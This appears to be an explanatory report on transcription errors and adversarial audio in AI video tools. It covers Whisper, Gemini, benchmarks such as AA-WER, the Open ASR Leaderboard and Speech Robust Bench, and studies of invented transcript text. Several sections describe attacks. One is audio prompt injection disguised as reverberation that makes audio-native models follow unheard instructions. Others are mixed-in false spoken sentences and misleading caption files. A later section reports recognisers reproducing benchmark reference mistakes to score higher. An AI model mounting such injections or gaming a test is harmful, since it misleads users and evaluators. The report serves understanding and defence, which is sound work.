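# Transcription errors and adversarial audio in AI video processing

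## How AI systems turn a video's soundtrack into words

AI video processing systems summarise, search and answer questions about videos. In a lecture, an interview or a council meeting, most of the content is in the speech, so these systems need a way to get words from the sound. Some transcribe the speech and pass the transcript to a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one piece after another. Others feed the sound directly into the language model. With either method, the model can work from words that nobody in the video said.

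When an AI system gets a video's soundtrack wrong, the cause is often a plain transcription error. The speech recogniser, a model that turns recorded speech into text, gets a name wrong, drops a word or writes a sentence where there was only silence. Adversarial audio is sound that someone has deliberately altered so that the system takes in false content. The alteration can be a faint signal computed to mislead the system, or just a second voice reading out a false sentence. The possible effects of these errors and alterations depend on the path the sound takes through the system, which differs even among products that look alike to their users.

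### From soundtrack to transcript

Suppose a bystander films an official at a press conference saying, "The minister did not say the bridge was safe yesterday," then uploads the clip and asks an AI system whether the minister called the bridge safe. In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and a separate language model uses the transcript to answer the question.

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a natural example of a speech recogniser. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe training it on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the accompanying transcripts. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes Whisper's tolerance of accents and background noise to the size and variety of that training data. Whisper is no longer the most accurate model of its kind, but it is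 still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts roughly 4.6 million downloads a month for its large-v3 version, compared with 568,000 for the nearest open rival.

The system first extracts the audio from the video file and resamples it. Digital audio is a list of numbers, called samples, each measuring the sound wave at one instant. A video soundtrack often has 48,000 samples per second, while Whisper uses 16,000. Samples can represent only frequencies below half the sampling rate, so nothing above 8,000 hertz (8 kHz) survives this step. A good resampler filters out those frequencies first, because they would otherwise reappear as false tones in the lower range. Speech loses little, since most of what distinguishes one word from another lies below the limit. The limit matters more for attacks. Young people hear up to about 20 kHz, so a signal too high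 for humans to hear is also too high to pass through a proper resampler to Whisper. An attacker has to find another way to hide the signal, within a range that people hear well.

Next the system looks for speech. Many pipelines put a separate filter, called voice activity detection, in front of the recogniser to discard stretches without speech. Whisper also has its own detector. Its developers included segments without speech in the training data and trained the model to output a special marker for them. The marker proved unreliable on its own, so Radford and colleagues combined it with a check on the average probability of the model's words. That check is in the code around the model. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, has no setting for it, so a copy of Whisper in production may run without the check.

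Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. It pads shorter clips to that length and works through longer ones window by window. It predicts timestamps along with the words and uses them to decide where the next window starts, so a bad timestamp can make it skip speech or transcribe the same speech twice.

The software converts each window into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. It analyses a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds and sorts the energy into 80 frequency bands, which gives 3,000 columns of 80 numbers. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as people perceive them. The numbers are logarithms, so quiet sounds still register beside loud ones.

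The model proper has two halves. The encoder turns the 3,000 columns into 1,500 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds, each describing the sound at that point in the light of the rest of the window. The decoder writes the text. It produces one word piece at a time (a short word, or a fragment of a longer one) and gives each candidate a probability that depends on the sound and on everything written so far:

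P(text | sound) = P(w₁ | sound) × P(w₂ | sound, w₁) × P(w₃ | sound, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁ is the first word piece, w₂ the second, and so on. After "The minister did", the decoder might have to choose between "not" and "say". Both are good English, so it has to use the audio to decide. If a cough covers the "not", the decoder may well pick "say". Every later step then builds on that choice, and the result is a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

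Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and it can write plausible text that the recording doesn't support. Early versions of Whisper often supplied a plausible name for the speaker, almost always the wrong one. Many transcripts in the training data named the speaker, so the model had learned to add a name even when the recording gave no clue to it. Further training on transcripts without speaker names stopped this, but the general problem remained. The developers list repeated loops, missing first or last words, and transcripts entirely unrelated to the audio among the unfixed errors. Papers call the last of these hallucination. A plainer name is "invented text", meaning fluent transcript text that matches no speech in the recording. Laboratory tests with silence and noise show most clearly where it comes from.

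Whisper can use the previous window's text as a guide to the next, which helps with a recurring name or an ambiguous sound but can also carry a mistake forward. Across seven collections of long recordings, using this context lowered the average error rate only from 10.2% to 10.0%, and on one collection it raised the rate from 4.6% to 6.2%.

At the end of this process, the language model receives plain text, which doesn't preserve the speaker's tone or show that more than one person spoke, unless another component labels the speakers. An ordinary transcript also omits the decoder's probabilities, so a word that was barely more probable than an alternative looks the same as one with no serious competitor.

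Microsoft's Azure AI Video Indexer, a service that analyses and catalogues recordings, follows this design. It extracts a transcript from the speech and can then translate it, according to *Get media transcription, translation, and language identification insights*. The *Azure AI Video Indexer release notes* say that in January 2024 Microsoft added a function that converts the extracted information into "prompt-ready" text, which a language model can use to write summaries or answer questions. *Azure AI Video Indexer insights* describes other functions that use the transcript to identify the names of people, places and brands, the topics of the recording, and the emotion of each sentence. The service works out the emotion from the transcript line, so if the official says "wonderful" angrily, the label may well be joy. A name that the recogniser gets wrong can also be wrong in the transcript,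 its translation, the index and the language model's answer.

### Models that take in sound, and tools that never do

An audio-native model is a language model that takes in encoded audio, with or without video frames, and needs no written transcript. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, sort these models by the form in which sound reaches the language model. In one design, the software matches each short stretch of sound to an entry in a fixed codebook, and the developers add those entries, called audio tokens, to the model's vocabulary alongside its word pieces. Another design keeps the encoder's continuous measurements and uses a component called an adapter to convert them into lists of numbers like those the model uses for words. A hybrid design uses both tokens and continuous measurements.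 Tokens are compact but keep less acoustic detail than continuous measurements do.

An audio-native model can receive tone, music and background noise that a cascade would lose, and it answers faster. But unlike a cascade, it leaves no transcript that a user who doubts an answer can check against the recording. If the user asks for a transcript afterwards, the model generates a new output, which may not match what it used to produce the answer.

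Google's Gemini models work this way by default. Google's video documentation describes a "static" mode that takes one frame per second and puts the frames and the audio into the model's context in a single pass. The audio takes up 32 tokens per second, or 115,200 per hour. Google's *Audio understanding* says that the software merges multiple channels into one and that the models can interpret sounds such as sirens and birdsong. The two pages give different figures for sound quality, 16 kilobits per second on the audio page and 1 kilobit per second on the video page. These are data rates, not sampling rates, so they are no reason to assume that Whisper's 8 kHz limit applies to Gemini.

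A third kind of tool uses a video's captions instead of its sound. One example is Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, Google's assistant for answering questions about documents and other sources that the user supplies. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) announced the new name in July 2026. When a user pastes in a YouTube link, Gemini Notebook imports only the text of the caption track, which either the uploader supplied or YouTube generated automatically (Google, *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*). If the user instead uploads an audio file, Gemini Notebook transcribes it on import and keeps the text, as a cascade does. The accepted file types include mp4 and avi, so a user could add the press-conference clip as either a YouTube link or a file and get a different transcript each way.

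When an AI system reads a video's captions instead of transcribing its audio, whoever supplies the captions controls the words it receives, and can mislead it with a false caption file without altering the sound. If the uploader typed the captions by hand, audio designed to mislead a speech recogniser has no effect on them. Automatic captions are produced by a speech recogniser, so such audio can still affect them. *Vídeo do YouTube no Gemini Notebook* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, warns that a name, acronym or number that is wrong in the captions will also be wrong in the answers, and advises readers to check such terms in legal, medical and technical material.

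Google has also begun to combine the routes in one model. Several of its Flash models, the faster and cheaper line, have an "agentic" mode, which loads the transcript, frames or audio as the question seems to require. Google claims the mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and recommends it as a general starting point. In Google's published sample response, the model looks through a lecture's transcript for the main topics, loads frames to verify the slides, and answers without loading any audio. Southern (2026), in *Google To Bring New Video Understanding Tech To Ask YouTube*, reports that a similar system will power the question box on YouTube's video pages.

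A test of Gemini in static mode measures what the model does with sound. The results may be of little use for predicting how the same model behaves in agentic mode, where it can answer one question from the audio and the next from a transcript.

### Measuring wrong words and added sound

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words (substitutions), D the number of missing words (deletions), I the number of extra words (insertions), and N the number of words spoken. The scoring software counts these errors by finding the fewest word changes that would turn a correct transcript into the system's.

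If a transcript of the official's ten-word sentence drops "not", it has one deletion and a word error rate of 1/10, or 10%. A transcript that keeps "not" but writes "a bridge" for "the bridge" has one substitution and the same error rate. Only the first error would lead the language model to conclude that the minister vouched for the bridge.

Such errors affect the word error rate even less in a long recording. In a ten-minute recording of 1,500 words, the lost "not" adds about 0.07 of a percentage point, and an invented ten-word sentence adds about 0.7. Word error rate is undefined for a recording with no speech, because N is zero, so tests on silence need a different measure. A recogniser that gets stuck repeating a phrase can have an error rate above 100%, because there is no limit on the number of extra words.

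The measure also counts differences that do not matter as errors. If the reference has "sixty-eight million dollars" and the recogniser writes "$68 million", a word-by-word count finds two errors in three words, though the recogniser got everything right. Radford and colleagues therefore convert both texts to a common style before scoring, which cut the measured error rate by up to half on several datasets. They also compared their conversion rules with another team's. The two sets of rules gave similar results on most datasets, but on three others OpenAI's rules lowered Whisper's error rate noticeably more. Two published error rates are comparable only if the researchers converted the text in the same way.

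Attack experiments need a further measure: how strong the added sound is beside the original. Researchers give this in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios:

ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀(P₁ / P₂) = 20 × log₁₀(A₁ / A₂)

P stands for power and A for amplitude, the size of the swings in the sound wave. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the multiplier is 10 for power and 20 for amplitude. A difference of 10 dB means ten times the power and about 3.2 times the amplitude, and 20 dB means a hundred times the power and ten times the amplitude.

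The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the original sound relative to the added sound. At 0 dB the two are equally powerful, at 20 dB the added sound has a hundredth of the original's power, and at −10 dB it has ten times the original's power. A high ratio means the added sound is relatively faint, but it may still be audible. A hiss that disappears under traffic noise is easy to notice in a quiet room, and a single ratio averaged over the whole clip doesn't show whether the hiss is masked in this way.

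### Three kinds of failure

The simplest transcription errors happen without an attacker. A speech recogniser may miss the word "not" because of a cough, or write words when nobody is speaking. When Zolkepli gave 42 recordings of a quiet room with no speech to Whisper large-v3, it produced words for most of them. A model that processes audio directly can make the same sort of mistake, but the wrong word may appear only in its answer.

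An adversarial perturbation is a signal that an attacker computes and adds to a recording to change a model's output. A person who plays the clip hears the official's sentence, perhaps with a little noise or echo, while the system extracts something else. The false content can go well beyond a changed word. Chen and colleagues made audio-native models follow instructions that listeners could not readily hear. They disguised the perturbation as natural reverberation, which is one way to hide a signal in frequencies that people hear well. They computed these signals with access to the models' internal parameters, which matters greatly in judging who could mount such an attack.

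Someone can add speech to a soundtrack without any computation, by mixing in an ordinary sentence such as "Engineers have since declared the bridge safe." The recogniser transcribes every word correctly, and the language model then treats the sentence as a fact about the bridge. A person may also believe it, but can notice that the voice does not belong to anyone on screen or lacks the echo of the room. A plain transcript removes both clues. The word error rate does not capture this failure, because the words are in the recording. A more accurate recogniser would not prevent it, and might transcribe the false sentence more faithfully.

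## Benchmarks of transcription accuracy and robustness

The best speech recognisers now make about two errors per hundred words on AA-WER, a well-known English test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. When OpenAI released GPT Transcribe in July 2026, The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* gave its error rate on the test as 3.31%, behind ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 at 2.3%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9% and Mistral's Voxtral Small at 3%. The rivals' figures match those in Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), published five months earlier. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now has Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview in first place at 1.7%, followed by Scribe v3 at 1.9% and Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 at 2.0%.

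### What the best scores are based on

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-WER, a benchmark that uses about eight hours of English audio from three collections. AA-AgentTalk, which counts for half the score, has 469 short recordings that the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The speakers come from 17 accent groups and use their own phones and computers to record scripted prompts, such as a request to pay off an overdue balance in instalments. About 70% of the recordings come from quiet rooms. A quarter of the score comes from 628 clips of European Parliament speeches from the public VoxPopuli collection, and the last quarter comes from six earnings calls of 14 to 22 minutes each. Within each collection, a recording counts in proportion to its length.

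In February, Scribe v2 had an error rate of 1.6% on the prompts, 1.8% on the parliament clips and 4.1% on the earnings calls, where people use technical language and talk over each other. The headline figure is the weighted average:

0.5 × 1.6% + 0.25 × 1.8% + 0.25 × 4.1% ≈ 2.3%

Artificial Analysis standardises the reference transcript and the model's transcript before counting errors, using the rules OpenAI wrote for Whisper plus some of its own. "7:00pm" and "7pm" count as the same, but omitting the dollar sign from "$50" counts as an error. The company has revised these rules twice since February. Over that time, the scores of Voxtral Small and Gemini 2.5 Pro each fell by 0.2 points, possibly only because of these revisions, so a lead of 0.1 points means little.

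Correcting the reference transcripts, the human transcripts against which systems are scored, made a much bigger difference. Artificial Analysis found many mistakes in the public ones. In one parliament clip the speaker says "Thank you Mr President", but the original reference has only "Mr President", so the benchmark penalised recognisers that transcribed all four words. After the company corrected the references, the average error rate fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on the earnings calls. Both drops are larger than the current gap between first place and most of the other systems.

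The software used to run a model can affect accuracy as much as the model itself. Artificial Analysis tested Whisper large-v3 at several companies that host it and measured error rates of 4.1%, 4.5% and 10.1% at three of them. The leaderboard doesn't explain the spread, but it could come from differences in how the hosts split the audio or in which of Whisper's built-in checks they leave out. Someone who knows only that a video tool "uses Whisper" can't tell which of these error rates applies.

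The table also includes audio-native models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores between 2.8% and 3.6%, depending on its settings. Artificial Analysis prompts such models to transcribe the audio word for word. Answering a user's question about a video is a different task, so the score is only indirect evidence of how well Gemini follows the speech in that case.

The Open ASR Leaderboard, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, covers more models and more kinds of speech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes 86 systems and 12 collections as of March 2026. On English clips of up to 30 seconds, Cohere Transcribe came first with an average error rate of 5.42%, and Whisper large-v3 had 7.44%. On longer recordings, Scribe v2 led with 7.32%, while Cohere Transcribe had 9.73% and Whisper 11.2%. The long recordings come partly from different sources, including 159 hours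 of interviews with many hesitations, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Scores also change between editions of the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models* reported 4.33% on long recordings for Scribe v1, lower than the 7.32% its successor Scribe v2 later scored. The most likely explanation is that the test became harder.

### Noise, distance and deliberate interference

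*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) alters clean recordings of audiobooks and TED talks in known ways to show which conditions cause transcription errors. An average over natural recordings can't show this, because the noise in them isn't controlled. The benchmark adds street and household noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 10 to 40 dB, simulates echoing rooms, changes the speed and pitch, and applies effects such as tremolo. It also includes computer-generated voices and real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties, for a total of 114 scenarios.

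Their basic measure is the increase in errors:

degradation = word error rate in the hard condition − word error rate on clean speech

They then divide this by an estimate of how much the sound quality fell, which comes from models trained to predict listeners' ratings. A recogniser that fails on slightly damaged audio therefore scores worse than one that fails only on badly damaged audio. The resulting scores are not percentages. On accented Spanish, NVIDIA's Canary had an error rate 205 percentage points higher than on clean Spanish, and its normalised score was about 700.

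The models in the study all date from before 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between their leaderboard and robustness rankings are still useful. Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time but came only fifth for robustness, while Whisper large-v2 was tenth on the leaderboard and first for robustness. Canary was unusually sensitive to echo and to changes of speed and pitch, which edited videos may contain. Whisper had by far the most trouble with real conversation at meetings and dinner parties, where its normalised score was 40.9 with distant microphones and 34.9 with close ones, compared with 3.1 for environmental noise.

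Speech Robust Bench also tests white-box adversarial attacks with a limit on loudness. Shah and colleagues computed some perturbations separately for each recording, and others, called universal, that were meant to work on recordings they were not computed for. The recording-specific perturbations raised Whisper large-v2's word error rate by 53.6 points on average, and the universal ones by only 6.2. Both were designed to make the transcript as wrong as possible, so the figures show how easily an attacker could ruin a transcript. The benchmark does not cover the harder task of making a chosen sentence appear in the transcript.

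Robustness to ordinary noise did not predict robustness to attack. Of the nine English models in the paper's main comparison, the large version of wav2vec 2.0, an older recogniser from Facebook, performed worst under ordinary damage to the audio but best against perturbations computed for single recordings, which raised its error rate by 31.1 points.

A newer benchmark, the Far-Field ASR Leaderboard, tests transcription of speech recorded at a distance. Treble Technologies, which sells acoustic simulations, launched it with Hugging Face in 2026. It covers echo, background noise and competing speech, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *Treble Technologies and Hugging Face Benchmark ASR Models*. Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* also has conditions in which the speaker moves. The web note *FFASR Leaderboard* reports that error rates in the noisiest distant condition are consistently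 several times as high as for the same speech close to the microphone. Treble has a commercial interest in that result. Shah and colleagues found a much smaller gap between distant and close microphones in real conversation, but they adjusted their scores for sound quality, which would shrink the gap.

Speech recognisers are also less accurate when they transcribe live than when they work from a recording. In tests of live recognisers by Artificial Analysis (2026), the live version of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had an error rate of 3.6%, compared with 2.2% for the version that transcribes recordings. Soniox, the least accurate service in the test, had an error rate of 11.9%.

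An average error rate can hide poor accuracy for some groups of speakers. Shah and colleagues found that models did worse with women on audiobooks and worse with men on TED talks and meetings. Age makes a clearer difference. In *On Top of Pasketti*, DrivenData's report on a 2026 children's speech competition, the best model got 36% of speech sounds wrong for children aged three and four, and 16% for those aged twelve and over. An established open model got 66% and 42% wrong for the same age groups. Neither AA-WER nor the main Open ASR average has a separate score for children, so a home video of children could be much harder to transcribe than either score suggests.

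### Models that have learned the test

Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that some developers trained their models on the leaderboard's public recordings. They use many datasets so that a suspiciously good result on one will stand out, and each part of the leaderboard includes at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use.

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026), a study from the voice AI company Hume, shows that benchmark optimisation goes beyond memorised sentences. The researchers looked for errors in the VoxPopuli reference transcripts by flagging passages where four recognisers all disagreed with the reference. About 40% of the clips had at least one flagged passage, and 93% of the flagged corrections also appeared in a set of human annotations. The researchers then checked whether 11 open models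 wrote what the speaker said or repeated the mistake in the reference.

Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that some models repeated the reference transcripts' mistakes 18 to 30% of the time. These models also had the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli. In a clip containing the words "Thank you, Mr President", six of the 11 models left out the audible "Thank you", which is also missing from the reference. The six included Cohere Transcribe, which ranks first on the leaderboard for short clips. Whisper large-v3, which ranks well below it, kept the words. When the researchers generated the same sentence in a synthetic copy of a more recent parliamentary speaker's voice, five of the six models included "Thank you".

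In a second experiment, the researchers silenced numbers in the recordings. A faithful transcript would leave a gap, but some of the strongest models supplied the exact missing number in roughly 30 to 40% of the examples from LibriSpeech, a dataset of public-domain audiobooks. In one parliamentary clip, a model gave a budget's year as 2011 although the year had been silenced. Some of these numbers can be guessed from the sentence, but several models supplied the missing number less often on new recordings of the same kind, which suggests that they had also learned from the sound of the benchmark recordings.

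Lebryk and colleagues tested that explanation by adding eight seconds of real VoxPopuli audio to the end of other recordings. This made models more likely to repeat the benchmark's mistakes when transcribing the audio before the added clip. Adding ordinary conversation to a VoxPopuli clip could have the opposite effect. The models can evidently recognize the words but write something else when given certain cues. The effect on users is limited, because the same models mostly transcribe faithfully outside the benchmark. However, it makes the benchmark's rankings less reliable, because a model can rank higher by reproducing errors.

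Hugging Face has responded by adding private recordings to its leaderboard, though the default average still excludes them. *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes about 30 hours of scripted and conversational speech from two data companies, in American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. The researcher Wei Chu pointed out in a comment that the two companies also sell training data to the developers of speech recognisers. Hugging Face had asked them not to sell these recordings, but accepts that similar data could still help a model. AA-WER also has a partial safeguard, since half its score comes from private recordings. On the corrected VoxPopuli references, a model that drops the "Thank you" is now penalised.

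### Errors that an average hides

A speech recogniser with an excellent overall score can still give a user a wholly false transcript. Suppose it transcribes all of AA-AgentTalk perfectly except for one 30-second recording, for which it writes an unrelated paragraph of the same length. That recording is 0.2% of the collection's 250 minutes, and the collection counts for half the score, so the overall error rate rises by about 0.1 points, which is also the difference between Scribe v3 and MAI-Transcribe-2.

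Other recognisers besides Whisper also invent text. For *HALAS* (2026), people marked inventions and loops in the output of several modern recognisers, and the share of affected recordings ranged from 21.4% to 43.8% depending on the model. These rates apply to the recordings in that collection and are weak evidence of the rates in everyday use. Thirteen words and phrases, including "thank you", "okay" and "you know", appeared in every model's list of inventions. They are so short and ordinary that a reader has no reason to doubt them.

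Poor sound can also make a recogniser more likely to choose the more familiar of two similar-sounding phrases. *MondegreensEval*, a 2026 benchmark, tests five versions of Whisper and one of wav2vec 2.0 for this error, using 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly the same but have different meanings. The wrong phrase is fluent English and close to the actual sound, so neither a reader nor a check for nonsense is likely to catch it.

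Researchers have proposed replacing the single error rate with several scores. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, start from a reversal like the lost "not" in the sentence about the bridge: a recogniser writes "skip the medication" for "take the medication". Their framework, SHALLOW, gives each transcript four scores, for added or changed words (lexical), similarity of sound (phonetic), grammar (morphological) and meaning (semantic). The lexical score weights additions most heavily, on the grounds that an added word usually has the least basis in the audio:

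lexical score = 0.5 × share of added words + 0.3 × share of replaced words + 0.2 × share of missing words

For the semantic score, software compares the meanings of single words and short phrases, then of the whole sentence. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), which adopts this score, explains that the last step includes an estimate of whether one sentence logically follows from the other. Three of the artificial examples that Koudounas and colleagues used to check the scores show how they diverge:

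| Error in the transcript | Word error rate | Lexical score | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "with magical stones" to a sentence about people playing chess | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Has "destroyed the fence" where the speaker said "painted the fence" | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Rewords "joined us for dinner" as "came over to eat with us" | 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Of these three sentences, the one about the fence has the lowest word error rate and the highest semantic score, so the separate scores reveal something that the average does not. But the lexical score, meant to measure invented content, is twice as high for the harmless paraphrase about dinner as for the magical stones. No single SHALLOW score identifies an invention, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. On real recordings, the scores tracked word error rate closely when transcripts were good, but much less closely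 when they were bad. The scores are therefore most useful on difficult audio, where two recognisers with the same error rate may fail in different ways.

Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, measure the effect on a cascade more directly. One language model writes questions from the correct transcript. A second answers them twice, once from the correct transcript and once from the recogniser's. A third judges whether each pair of answers means the same thing. The result is the Answer Error Rate:

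answer error rate = questions whose two answers differ in meaning / all questions

The recognisers that Pulikodan and colleagues tested are old, but their finding that word error rate and answer error rate can diverge probably still matters. On VoxPopuli, Whisper's small version had a word error rate of 38.48% and its large version 18.96%, yet their answer error rates were almost the same, at 45.67% and 43.45%. On LibriSpeech, wav2vec 2.0 large had a lower word error rate than Whisper large (2.76% against 4.41%) but a slightly higher answer error rate (26.43% against 25.40%). Pulikodan and colleagues suggest that all the recognisers get the same rare words wrong, and that the answers often depend on those words.

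A transcript with fewer than three errors per hundred words seems unlikely to spoil a quarter of the answers. The questions came from single short utterances, so one wrong name could affect several of them. The researchers also report no control in which the second model answers twice from the same correct text, so it is unclear how many differences came from the language models themselves. The comparison between recognisers is more trustworthy than the rates.

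Using a language model to correct the transcripts cut the word error rate of Whisper's base version on VoxPopuli from 36.91% to 19.15%. But it raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0 large on LibriSpeech from 2.76% to 4.33%, because the language model changed words that were already right.

### How close the tests come to a video soundtrack

Most of the recordings in these benchmarks have one person speaking at a time, into a microphone meant for them. GigaSpeech, one of the Open ASR collections, is the closest to online video, with 40 hours of test audio from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube. The Open ASR leaderboard also includes three hours of TED talks. In AA-AgentTalk, only 5% of the prompts imitate media such as documentaries, interviews and sports commentary, and volunteers read them aloud from a script, so they lack the music and crowd noise of real media.

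Speech Robust Bench includes effects and echoes that video editors use, but it applies the simulated ones to clean speech one at a time, which makes it possible to trace an error to its cause. A news clip can have music, traffic and a second voice at once, and adding up the separate scores does not predict how accurately a system will transcribe it.

Videos also often have several speakers, and a transcript can get every word right but attribute a sentence to the wrong person. Artificial Analysis has begun to test this with 97 English conversations, some of them synthetic, among two to eight people. It measures the share of words that a service assigns to the wrong speaker or to nobody. In an interview, such an error could make a reporter's accusation look like the guest's admission without changing the word error rate.

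*MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tests audio-native models on music and other sounds as well as speech. It has 12,000 open questions about audio clips, and a judging model checks whether a description of the clip supports each answer. All ten models tested gave unsupported answers most often about music and least often about speech, and even Gemini 3.7 Flash had an overall rate of 36.5%. The questions are about what is in the clip, so the benchmark does not measure the error rate for transcribing words spoken over music.

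## Errors found in transcripts from real use

Benchmarks measure how often speech recognisers make errors, but they provide little information about what those errors look like in everyday speech or whom they harm. To find out, someone has to compare a transcript, or a document written from one, with what people said. Researchers have done this with recorded interviews, auditors with medical notes, and patients and police officers with records about their own cases.

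### Invented text in interviews

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The 437 participants talked about their lives, described pictures and retold fairy tales. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of these interviews into 13,140 roughly sentence-length clips, averaging ten seconds, and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service with its default settings. The speech is spontaneous, but the researchers generated the transcripts for the study, so it doesn't measure errors in a product that people were already using.

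The researchers transcribed every clip twice, in April and May 2023, because they expected Whisper to transcribe real speech similarly each time but to invent different text. They used software to find clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked those clips by hand. In one clip, the speaker says "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts start with "Take the bread and add butter", which is nearly right. The April transcript then adds an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, while the May transcript adds one to dip sticks in egg wash.

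The researchers confirmed invented text in transcripts of 187 clips (1.4%). For some of these clips, it appeared in only one of the two runs, so 312 of about 26,300 transcripts (1.2%) contained it. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses clips for which Whisper invented the same words both times.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful. Whisper added violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes in 19% of the transcripts. In 13% it made up names, relationships or health conditions, and in 8% it wrote as if it were a broadcaster or other authority, for example by thanking viewers or sending them to a website. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. One speaker said someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The researchers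 judged the text by the harm it could do if it entered a court or medical record, and didn't trace any actual harm to a speaker.

Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background. They suspected pauses, because on average 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group. Clips with more silence were more likely to produce invented text, but so were clips with more words. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference in silence between the two groups raises the odds of invented text by only about 28%, too little to explain the whole gap. The evidence about the cause is clearer in laboratory tests, where researchers control the silence.

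In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers reran the 187 clips, and only 12 still produced invented text. The drop is too large to be due to chance, because 125 of the clips had produced invented text in both earlier runs. Nine of the remaining 12 were from people with aphasia. The researchers also reran 250 randomly chosen clips and found one new case of invented text.

*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that produced no harmful inventions on the same AphasiaBank recordings, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. Zolkepli's 2026 tests with silent rooms showed that the standard versions still invent text. Zolkepli also points out that developers trained other recognisers, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so those models may have learned to invent text too.

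Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text when they ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, the researchers had chosen these clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favours the other services. A fair test would also include clips on which the others were likely to fail. HALAS has since found invented text from several other recognisers.

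### From short clips to whole recordings

An error rate of about 1% per clip can still mean that most long transcripts contain invented text. If every ten-second stretch has the same chance p of producing an invention, independently of the others, then for a recording with n stretches:

chance of at least one invention = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1.2%, the chance of at least one invention is about 13% for a two-minute recording and 99% for an hour-long one. These figures are rough because inventions may cluster in difficult passages, and in a long recording Whisper can carry a mistake from one window into the next.

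The results in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (Dolev, Lutz and Aepli, 2024) are at least compatible with that estimate. Whisper large-v3 transcribed sixteen mock clinical interviews of about two minutes each, and four of the transcripts contained a sentence that nobody had said. The formula predicts about two, but with so few recordings, the true share of such transcripts could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

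Swiss German has no standard written form, so Whisper wrote its transcripts in Standard German and was in effect translating. In one interview, a woman talked about her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much." In another, it added "That really strained me" just before the speaker said that something had upset her. At the end of a third, it added a subtitle credit with a real person's name. A reader would easily see that the credit was out of place, but would have no reason to doubt the sentence added to the second transcript. The researchers were preparing to transcribe interviews with psychiatric patients for a suicide prevention study, where a sentence like that could matter a great deal.

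Whisper also got spoken words wrong. It wrote that a speaker ate something "huge" in the evening when she had said "small", and changed quarter past six to 4.15. Yet when 28 German speakers rated 119 sentences for how well they preserved the meaning, the average was 4.36 out of 5. Dolev and colleagues were impressed overall and considered Whisper ready to use for Swiss German, provided that users check the recording when in doubt. But a reader would have little reason to doubt "huge" or the added remark about strain.

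Some of Whisper's users have reported much higher rates. According to Fortune (2024), a University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and a developer found it in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. These users had already noticed a problem, and they did their own counts without publishing a method. Their figures don't necessarily contradict those of Koenecke and colleagues, who counted single sentences rather than whole transcripts. A public meeting can easily last an hour, so its transcript has many sentences where invented text could appear.

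### Medical notes and the second source of error

AI scribes, which record medical consultations and write notes about them, work much like a cascade that summarises videos. Either the recogniser or the language model can introduce an error, and readers often can't tell from the finished note which one did.

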